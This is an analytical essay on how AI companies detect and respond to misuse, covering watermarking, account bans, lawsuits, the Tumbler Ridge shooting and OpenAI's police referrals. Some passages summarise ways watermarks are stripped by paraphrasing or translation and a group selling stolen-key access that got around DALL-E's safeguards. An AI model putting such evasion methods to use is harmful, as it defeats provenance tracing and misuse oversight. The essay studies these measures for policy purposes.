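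Short texts contain too few word choices to give a clear watermark signal, which is a serious weakness when most of an operation's output is social media comments. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, also made Google's watermark significantly harder to detect. Image watermarks have similar problems. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested a general removal method that cut the best detection rate among the sturdier designs to 43 per cent.

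Even an intact watermark usually shows only which company's model produced a text. To find the account, the provider must still search its logs, unless it gives each user a separate mark. Separate marks would make attribution much easier, but they would also let the provider identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet.

Providers can also attach signed provenance data to an image or video. The data records which tool made the file, and a cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. This method produces very few false accusations, because a forger would need the provider's signing key. But the record is attached to the file, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and it can't help trace a paragraph that someone copies into a Facebook post. Platforms also have to read the record and display it. Schaul (2025) described a test in which the Washington Post uploaded a video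 made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it did so in the description.

Careful offenders can evade watermarks and signatures. A propagandist can remove a mark or rewrite a text, while an honest user making a birthday card has no reason to. A missing mark therefore does not prove that a file came from elsewhere. A mark that remains is evidence of where the file came from, but not that anyone used it to deceive.

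### Tips from other companies

Other companies can supply facts missing from a provider's own logs. WhatsApp could see accounts contacting strangers about investments, while OpenAI could see people drafting the messages and doing the bookkeeping.

AI providers can also help each other. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a propaganda operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was the work of an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". OpenAI made the connection through Anthropic's public report, but only after each company had dealt with the actor separately. Private exchanges can be faster and avoid alerting offenders to what investigators have noticed, but outsiders cannot check them.

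Sharing tips can also spread a mistake. If OpenAI wrongly identifies a freelance translator as a fraudster and passes on her email address, she could lose access to several services, and an appeal to OpenAI would not restore her other accounts. A company that receives a tip should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate and look for its own evidence, as OpenAI says it did after hearing from WhatsApp. It should also tell its partners when a tip turns out to be wrong.

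### Several providers, or none

Operators who lose access to one model can often use another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes Chinese actors who appeared to have used, or tried to use, models from both OpenAI and another American AI lab. Later that year, OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts for work on phishing and malware. Their users had asked ChatGPT how to automate more of that work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

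A refusal may not stop a campaign either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one that apparently went ahead without ChatGPT after the model declined to help. In their own reports, the operators mentioned models they ran locally, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned of this because the operators came back to ChatGPT for other work, and it would probably have learned nothing if they had used the local models for everything.

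A provider's ability to enforce its rules is weakest with open-weight models, because it has no user accounts to monitor. Watermarks like those used in Gemini don't solve the problem, because the software that runs the model adds them, and whoever runs that software can leave them out. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests before release and write conditions into the licence, but it will seldom learn that anyone has broken those conditions.

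Banning propagandists hinders them somewhat, although some people consider it pointless. The Russian and Iranian operators disguised their location to use ChatGPT when they could have downloaded a free model, so they evidently found ChatGPT better or more convenient. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets, which he thought they would have struggled to do a few years ago. Bans will probably hinder propagandists less as free models improve.

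The disruption is often temporary. OpenAI exposed the operation with the little-watched YouTube channel in October 2024 and saw it again in 2025. In June 2025, it also listed "recidivist" activity by another operation, STORM-2035. When operators return, their old habits can help investigators recognise them. If they move to an open-weight model instead, the provider can no longer see their activity, and investigators at social media companies have to find them from their posts alone.

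The existence of other models limits what a provider can promise, but it has less bearing on the provider's right to refuse requests. OpenAI can decline to write a fraudster's messages even if another model would write them. The existence of other models matters more for measures that burden innocent users. If determined propagandists can easily switch to another model, it is harder to justify reading more of everyone else's conversations to catch them.

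### Taking misusers to court

AI providers can sue people who misuse their models. In December 2024, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using keys stolen from paying customers to reach DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and of building software that let others use it and get around its safeguards. Microsoft said they then sold this access, along with instructions for making harmful images.

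The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the group's operation. According to the company's account in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Masada, 2025), members of the group then speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement.

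The suit reportedly gave Microsoft the website and the names, and caused a good deal of distrust among the group's members. Money was unlikely to be the main benefit, since a Virginia judgment is hard to collect in Iran. The suit also gave Microsoft a court's authority over a website it did not own, which none of its internal tools could provide.

Microsoft's case was easier to bring than a suit over propaganda would be. Its main complaint was that the defendants had got in with stolen keys, which is unlawful whatever images they requested, so it did not have to prove what anyone had done with a particular image afterward. OpenAI would have a much harder time suing the people who invented the seven journalists, because they opened their own accounts and asked for help with articles. It would also have to find out who they were. Its investigators thought the activity looked like the work of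 a commercial firm that ran influence campaigns for hire, but they could not identify the firm or its client.

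## Tumbler Ridge: a banned user and no call to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, for violating its usage policy, but it did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. Survivors, victims' families, the school district and the province have since sued OpenAI in California.

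OpenAI struggled to find out what users had done with its outputs when it investigated propaganda and fraud. In the Tumbler Ridge case, its staff had read alarming conversations eight months before the attack, and the dispute is over whether they should have told anyone.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI gave its fullest account on 26 February 2026, in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the company has acknowledged considering at the time whether to alert the police.

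She then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users failed to detect. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

Other details of the June decision come from press reports and unproven allegations, which do not quite match. The Next Web (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the plaintiffs claim that two reviewers believed the user posed a credible threat and wanted to report her. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes a broader allegation that the whole investigations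 team believed this and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). If the whole team agreed, the leaders overruled the company's own experts, whereas two reviewers out of a dozen could have lost an ordinary internal argument.

Thirty suits filed on 2 September also alleged that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, had overruled the recommendation in order to protect OpenAI's image. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", which means they believe it but do not yet have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. His statement was less specific about whether reviewers had recommended a report.

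### "Credible and imminent planning"

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI did not refer the account because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. A user who described violent fantasies would not meet that standard without signs of a plan, and a plan with no date might not meet it either. O'Leary defended this caution as a way to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong.

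Imminence is the hardest part of the threshold to defend. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so OpenAI was correct if it thought in June that no attack was imminent. But the police could have used that time to talk to the user or check whether she could get a gun. Imminence is a sensible requirement for officers deciding whether to break down a door, but less so for a company deciding whether to pass on information.

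OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria and can now refer a user to the police even if the user has not revealed the details of a plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if the company discovered it today. She also wrote that outside experts had begun helping to refine the criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes probably came before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. That timing may matter in court. American courts generally do not accept safety improvements made after an injury as proof of earlier carelessness, but this protection does not cover changes made before the injury.

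### What the ban achieved

The ban closed one account and showed the user that OpenAI had noticed her, but it did not alert anyone who could have helped her or protected others. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy, points out that platforms remove accounts to enforce their own standards, and that removals do not work as a way to report public dangers. OpenAI still says that most of its bans for violence remain between the company and the user, although in sensitive cases it may contact others better placed to help.

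A ban works reasonably well against a spammer who needs the service to send spam, but it does little to reduce the danger from someone who may shoot people, because that person can do so without ChatGPT. The provider also can no longer monitor the user, unless she returns and it recognises her.

Leaving the account open and watching it would have let OpenAI keep collecting that evidence. But OpenAI would also have kept serving someone it considered too dangerous to serve, and the plaintiffs could have sued over that instead. A report to the police gives the information to people who can visit her, talk to her family or take away a gun, which neither banning her nor watching her account does.

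Requiring stronger evidence for a police referral than for a ban is reasonable, since a police visit can do far more harm than a closed account. But in June 2025, OpenAI apparently did nothing for cases that fell between the two. It could have asked an outside threat assessor to review the conversations, or sent the police a report marked non-urgent.

### An apology and a list of promises

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two days before O'Leary's letter and came away disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister threatened legislation. In the letter, OpenAI promised to:

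- keep strengthening its referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- point users in distress to help in their own area
- get better at detecting banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous
- periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence

In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered to review previously flagged accounts and to give Canadian experts access to the company's safety office. In *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) objected that Altman was offering internal changes in place of government oversight. The objection has merit because OpenAI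 wrote the new threshold, decides who meets it and can change it again. The B.C. government (2026) has asked Ottawa for reporting thresholds that would apply to every AI company in Canada.

Altman's apology appeared on 24 April, a month after he had promised it. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account, in a letter that Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) printed in full. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that in September British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, conduct he called inexcusable and disgraceful.

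### What the suits claim

The province and the local school board sued Altman and four OpenAI entities on 21 September 2026. They want OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, found that their eight legal claims match word for word the first eight in a suit that the family of a murdered education assistant filed in April. The families add three more claims, including wrongful death. By mid-November, 41 suits were pending.

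The main claim is negligent failure to warn the police. American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, so a passer-by who overhears a threat in a café and does nothing has usually broken no law. The plaintiffs therefore need an exception, and they rely on one from a 1976 case about a psychotherapist.

Their claim of negligent undertaking avoids that obstacle. Someone who had no duty to help can become liable by starting to help and doing it carelessly. Suppose a shopkeeper volunteers to watch a street for fires at night, and the neighbours cancel their own patrol. If he falls asleep and a fire breaks out, he may be liable for the damage. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI publicly took on detecting threats and referring them to the police, and then did it badly.

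Sharma notes that nobody has yet tested whether the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI in this way. Reliance looks like the weak point, since the RCMP did not know about the account and can hardly say that it held back because OpenAI was monitoring it. A plaintiff can also succeed by showing that the careless help increased the danger, but the ban seems to have left the victims in about as much danger as if OpenAI had never looked. The claim also gives companies an awkward incentive to promise nothing and monitor nobody, since that would make them harder to sue.

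The plaintiffs also claim negligent entrustment, as one might against someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is dangerous. OpenAI would presumably answer that it did not know it was serving her again. The plaintiffs further allege that the company aided and abetted the shooting, failed to warn users and the public about ChatGPT's risks, and designed the product badly.

OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This defence fits the claims about what ChatGPT told the user much better than the claim that OpenAI's staff should have called the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT refused her over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support the model's design, but they also show that refusals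 do little by themselves, because a user can receive 1,800 of them without anyone at the company taking another look.

### California or British Columbia

OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia. An American court can dismiss a suit if a foreign court is available and clearly better placed to hear it. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the victims, police, doctors and school officials are in the province, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. In a motion quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI also argued that local courts are best suited to judge questions about British Columbia's policing, mental health care and gun laws.

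The families reply that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. They also say that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some of them with little more than funeral costs if the cases are heard there. OpenAI is asking for the province's courts, but the province agrees with the families. Its attorney general says the decision not to report was made in the United States.

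OpenAI took the opposite position when Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario over copyright, arguing that the case belonged in an American court. The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reports that Ontario's appeal court rejected that argument in November. The two disputes involve different facts, and defendants often look for the most favourable court, so the contrast is weak evidence of who is right in California.

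No ruling on where the suits should be heard had been reported by 7 December 2026, when OpenAI again asked for them to be dismissed. Shortly before that, a federal judge had refused to keep the conversations sealed and ordered OpenAI to remove most of the redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The judge rejected the company's argument that a federal communications privacy law covered the accounts. The records may settle some of the disagreement over what reviewers saw in June 2025.

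### The therapist's duty

The 1976 case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, arose from a killing in Berkeley. In 1969, a student told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from a trip abroad. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later the student killed her.

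Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court created a new duty. If a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court accepted that patients need confidentiality but thought a serious danger to someone's life mattered more. A dissenting judge warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and that therapists would have more people committed to protect themselves from lawsuits.

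In 1980, however, the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable victim. In 1985, California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

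Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but the court in *Tarasoff* based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a licence is only one sign of such a relationship. OpenAI's answer is also risky because the 1985 limits protect psychotherapists. If a court created a new duty for AI companies, OpenAI might be unable to use those limits.

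A less noticed part of *Tarasoff* helps the company more. The court held that the campus police, who also knew about the threat, had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with the student. Knowing about a danger was therefore not enough to create a legal duty. The plaintiffs must show that OpenAI's relationship with its user was more like the psychologist's relationship with the student than that of the officers who questioned and released him.

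### From one patient to a billion users

It would be odd to say that OpenAI has a therapist's relationship with all its users. A therapist accepts each patient, meets them in person and learns their history. OpenAI accepts almost anyone who signs up, and Kwon put the number of users at more than one billion, according to MobileSyrup (2026).

The difference in scale matters most for the second half of the *Tarasoff* rule, which covers dangers the therapist should have recognised. Under it, OpenAI would be responsible for every threat that a careful reader could have found in a billion people's conversations, so it would have to search all of them closely and report anything doubtful. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, points out that the same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, which together include virtually everything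 people write.

The first half of the rule covers dangers the therapist has recognised, and it carries over much better. Once a dozen employees were discussing one account, the number of other users no longer mattered much. The employees were like clinic staff meeting about a worrying patient, though they knew far less about the user. A duty that applied only when trained reviewers had concluded that a user was a serious danger to others would not require OpenAI to search anyone else's conversations.

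Such a duty could encourage companies to stop looking, or to tell reviewers not to write down their conclusions. A court deciding one lawsuit at a time can do little about that, but a legislature could require large providers to maintain a review process and document it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

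The requirement of an identifiable victim is harder to adapt. The suits allege a threat to "real people", but the sealed conversations may determine whether the user identified a particular person. A provider usually could not find and warn a victim, but it could tell the police without knowing who the victim was. The requirement therefore makes more sense for warnings to individuals than for reports to the authorities.

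### "One telephone call"

The case for following serious harm off the platform is strongest here. The victims had no contract with OpenAI and no way to protect themselves from a danger they did not know about. OpenAI had built a system to find such users, and it had found one. Staff had read her conversations and considered her dangerous enough to ban. If the allegations are true, some of them also thought the police should know. The province argues in its complaint, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Someone who alone knows of a serious danger to others, and can easily pass the information on, has a strong moral reason to do so even where the law does not require it.

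In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, disputes the idea that OpenAI had the crucial information. Diab notes that the police already knew the banned user well. They had answered several mental health calls at her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized guns from the household, though the lawful owner later petitioned successfully to get them back. OpenAI had only the text of her conversations, without the history that professionals use to judge whether a threat is real. Diab fears that a legal duty to report would flood the police with ambiguous cases and make people afraid to discuss their feelings with a chatbot.

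These facts weaken the province's argument about causation, because the RCMP might have treated OpenAI's call as one more worrying report about someone it already knew. They also weaken the argument for staying silent. OpenAI lacked the context to tell whether the threat was real, and the police, who had that context, had not seen the conversations. A company in that position has a good reason to let the police make the assessment, especially when its staff have already read the chats, which is the step that most invades privacy.

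OpenAI's best defence is that the June account looked like a less obvious warning before the attack than it does now. At the time, it was one of the accounts that the company's systems had flagged for violent content, and most people who write about violence never hurt anyone. If OpenAI had to report every account like this one, many harmless people could get a visit from the police. Geist warns of this too, but accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have done more good than the ban.

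We know the result only in hindsight, which is a good reason not to judge the decision by it. That is a weaker answer to the plaintiffs' claim that reviewers recommended calling the police, because the reviewers would have done so in June 2025, before anyone knew what would happen. If the plaintiffs prove that claim, the best evidence about whether OpenAI acted reasonably will be how it treated similar cases. Suppose its leaders rejected 100 such recommendations that year, and 99 of the users harmed nobody. The decision would then look like an ordinary application of a strict policy, and the question would be whether a chance to prevent one attack justifies 99 needless police visits. If this was the only recommendation they rejected, it would be much harder for OpenAI to defend the decision by appealing to hindsight.

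## OpenAI's police referrals and the cost of monitoring users

The Tumbler Ridge suits concern a police referral that OpenAI did not make. After loosening its criteria, the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. To find those users, it also scans the conversations of people who pose no danger, so the case for the system depends on how often it is right and how much it harms everyone else.

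### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI flags conversations for human review using classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Trained staff read the flagged material. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, they escalate the case for a deeper investigation, in which OpenAI assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

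OpenAI's threshold for a referral is still an "imminent and credible" risk to others. But OpenAI says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, so it must be interpreting "imminent" more loosely than it did in June 2025, though outsiders cannot tell how much more loosely.

Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT steers people who want to hurt themselves towards help, while OpenAI sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers. When the company described this arrangement in August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is sensible, but some people who threaten others are also suicidal, and reviewers then have to decide which rule applies.

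OpenAI can also alert people who know the user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom it can notify when the user may need support. A parent knows far more than a reviewer about whether a threat is serious, and a call from a parent is less frightening than a visit from an armed officer. But an alert could put a parent in danger if the teenager is threatening that parent.

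### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI disclosed in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post does not break the total down by country or agency, or separate threats against particular people from broader plots. It also omits the number of arrests or charges, figures for earlier quarters, and the number of users or conversations from which the referrals came.

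OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence of success. One, from Florida, was about cyberstalking. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and a condition of his release in August was that he stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

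If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But an arrest doesn't show that it is true, and the missing replies matter because the same message can read as a plan if ChatGPT had asked him what he intended to do, or as fiction if ChatGPT had been helping him write a crime story. A provider that refers someone to the police should hand over both sides of the relevant exchange.

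Rijo reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. The reports will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or error rates. The most useful addition would be the number of referrals that the police looked into, the number they dismissed and the number that led to charges. OpenAI would have to get this information from the police, who may not always share it.

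The October post also announced new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. It will give all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, less detail about past mass attacks, even if that detail is available elsewhere, and will not reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons. It will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when the question is harmless. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

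The limits make ChatGPT less helpful to a historian of school shootings, but they burden each user only slightly, because nobody has to read the user's conversations or guess at a motive. Ending the chat is more questionable. It stops the model from encouraging someone's obsession, but it may also cut off a lonely person from the only conversation in which help was being suggested.

### What Anthropic and Google report

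Anthropic does not publish how many users it refers to the police over violence. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers banned accounts, appeals, and reports about child sexual abuse, and links to separate reports on government requests for data.

Anthropic's privacy policy gives it considerable discretion to disclose personal data. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the text before and after 8 July 2026. The old version let Anthropic disclose personal data if it determined this was necessary to protect someone's health and safety. The new one requires a "good-faith belief" that disclosure is reasonably necessary, but the purposes now include preventing serious harm to property and dealing with "other illegal activity". Neither version requires the danger to be imminent. The policy covers only what Anthropic may do, and the company may in practice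 be as cautious as OpenAI.

One known case suggests otherwise, though it involved a threat to the company itself. According to The American Prospect, citing the San Francisco Standard, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had written to Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told the Standard that he had been joking. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told the police he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The company would not give them the messages, citing internal policy.

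Anthropic was right to call the police. The man had named a victim and a weapon, and a company need not wait to find out whether such a message is a joke. Withholding his messages was a mistake, because the police could not compare the company's alarming summary with what he had written. It also did little to protect his privacy, since Anthropic had already named him, and the full text was his best chance of showing that he was not serious.

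Google's terms are vaguer. ConductAtlas' *Google may report violations to authorities* finds that Google's privacy policy allows such reports, as do the terms of 270 of the 343 platforms the site tracks. Google also says it may report child abuse content in Google Chat, its messaging app, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse. Neither provision specifies how serious a threat by a user of Gemini, Google's chatbot, must be before Google calls the police.

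OpenAI reports child abuse far more often than it refers users to police over violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, about 84 per cent of them through hash-matching. These totals overstate the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image. But a hash match with a known image is strong evidence of an offence.

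NCMEC also reviews these reports before sending them to the police. A company that suspects a user of planning a shooting has no such clearinghouse. It must choose the right police force, possibly in a foreign country, as OpenAI did through the FBI in the Brazilian case. A similar body for threats of violence could employ professional threat assessors, combine reports from several companies about the same person and discard the weak ones. It would also hold a central file on people who had committed no crime, so it would need strict rules on deleting reports that led to no further action.

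### A thousand dangerous people among a billion

People who plan serious violence are so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, plans serious violence in a given year. Also suppose an automated filter catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would produce 900 true flags and about a million false ones.

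Human reviewers then read all of these conversations. They keep 90 per cent of the true flags and dismiss 99 per cent of the false ones. If OpenAI refers everyone who is left, the police hear about 810 people who are planning violence and about 10,000 who are not. More than nine in ten referrals are mistakes, even though neither stage performs badly.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Planners referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are right |
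|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 10,000 | 7% |
| One user in 100,000 is a planner | 8,100 | 10,000 | 45% |
| One user in 10 million is a planner | 81 | 10,000 | under 1% |
| The filter catches 99% of planners | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.01% of others | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Reviewers keep 99% of true flags | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

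Catching more of the planners hardly changes the share of mistakes, but cutting false flags to a tenth reduces it a great deal. Making that cut in either the filter or the review would spare 9,000 people a police visit. It is better to make it in the filter, because reviewers would then read about 100,000 harmless people's conversations instead of a million.

OpenAI makes a little over 200 referrals a quarter, or about 800 a year, far below the 10,810 in the example. A third, stricter stage, like OpenAI's deeper investigations, could reduce the example's total to about that level. If that stage kept half of the planners who reached it and 4 per cent of the others, OpenAI would refer 405 planners and 400 other people. About half of the referrals would then be right, but the company would miss almost 600 of the 1,000 planners. A total of 800 could also consist almost entirely of planners or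 almost entirely of harmless people, so the number of referrals alone is very weak evidence of how well the system works.

The example also simplifies in two ways. It assumes that reviewers can judge a flagged conversation independently of the filter, but a violent short story that the filter wrongly flags may mislead a tired reviewer for the same reason. It also counts flagging anyone who is not planning violence as purely a mistake, though some of these people may be in serious distress and welcome a visit from a nurse, if not from the police.

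How many mistaken referrals are acceptable depends on what the police can prevent. Suppose that a tenth of the 810 planners would have gone through with an attack and that the police stop half of those. They would prevent about 40 attacks, with roughly 250 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that ratio if a mistake meant a polite conversation at the door, but fewer would if it could mean 54 days in custody.

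The number of planners is the hardest to find out. Mother Jones (2026) reports that only a few attackers are known to have used chatbots. But it also reports that several leaders in behavioural threat assessment, the profession that tries to identify people who may be moving towards violence, see a growing number of high-risk cases involving chatbots. More people use chatbots every year, so some of that growth would have happened even if chatbots made nobody more dangerous.

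### Reading and keeping the conversations

In the hypothetical example, the most common harm is having a stranger read a private conversation, which happens to about a million innocent people. A user who writes about wanting to hit an abusive husband may include details she has told nobody else. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access, makes them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but she may still mind that someone read her conversation.

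A user may not know that OpenAI can report her conversations to the police. Al-Sibai complained in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that OpenAI had disclosed the practice in the middle of a long blog post about mental health. A short notice when someone opens an account would be fairer, and so would a reminder when a conversation turns to violence. The reminder would tip off some people planning an attack, but it might also make a few of them stop.

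Monitoring also gives a provider a reason to keep conversations longer, because reviewers looking for a pattern over several months need the earlier chats. Anthropic says it normally keeps conversations for 30 days if users do not let it train models on them, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says it keeps them for five years if they do. The five-year period is for training rather than policing, but it leaves far more for an investigator to find. Anthropic can still use a conversation to improve its models if it has flagged that conversation for safety review, even when the user has opted out of training.

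Courts and police can demand data that a company has stored. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. Police requests for the content of users' conversations rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. OpenAI does not grant every request. It disclosed data in response to only one of the 10 emergency requests from the second half of 2025.

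A referral avoids that check because the company decides on its own to send the material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has argued that police should need a warrant to obtain people's conversations with chatbots. But the US Constitution's limits on searches generally bind only the government, so OpenAI can search its own logs without asking a judge. The American Prospect called Anthropic's report about the man with the rifle "pre-crime policing" without due process.

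OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to this kind of concern in September 2025, writing that conversations with an AI system deserve the kind of protection given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, but that threats to someone's life should be an exception. Doctors do have such exceptions, but they know their patients much better than OpenAI's reviewers know a user, so the comparison also supports asking OpenAI for stronger evidence than a doctor would need.

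A mistaken police visit can do serious harm. About a fifth of the people American police shoot and kill have a known mental illness, by the Washington Post's count, and a person in crisis may react badly to officers at the door. OpenAI can lower this risk by telling the police how uncertain it is and describing any signs of distress, so that they can send a mental health worker with the officers. If OpenAI reports only that a user "plans to kill" someone, the police are more likely to treat the threat as certain and send officers alone.

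### People who stop asking

A chatbot could help some of the people most likely to be put off by monitoring. A man who is frightened by his own violent thoughts might ask ChatGPT how to control them, but not if he expects OpenAI to report him to the police. If enough people like him stay silent, referrals could increase violence instead of reducing it.

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes what people look up comes from a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. He compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views had been growing before the disclosures, then fell by about a fifth. Other events may have contributed, and page views cannot show why any particular reader stayed away, but the timing of the drop is consistent with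 readers being afraid.

The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches instead. They had raters judge how sensitive 282 search terms were, then tracked how often people in 11 countries searched for them. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms that they might expect to get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally embarrassing terms. The second result is more relevant to chatbots, because it suggests that people who feel watched also become more reluctant to ask about private matters that no government cares about.

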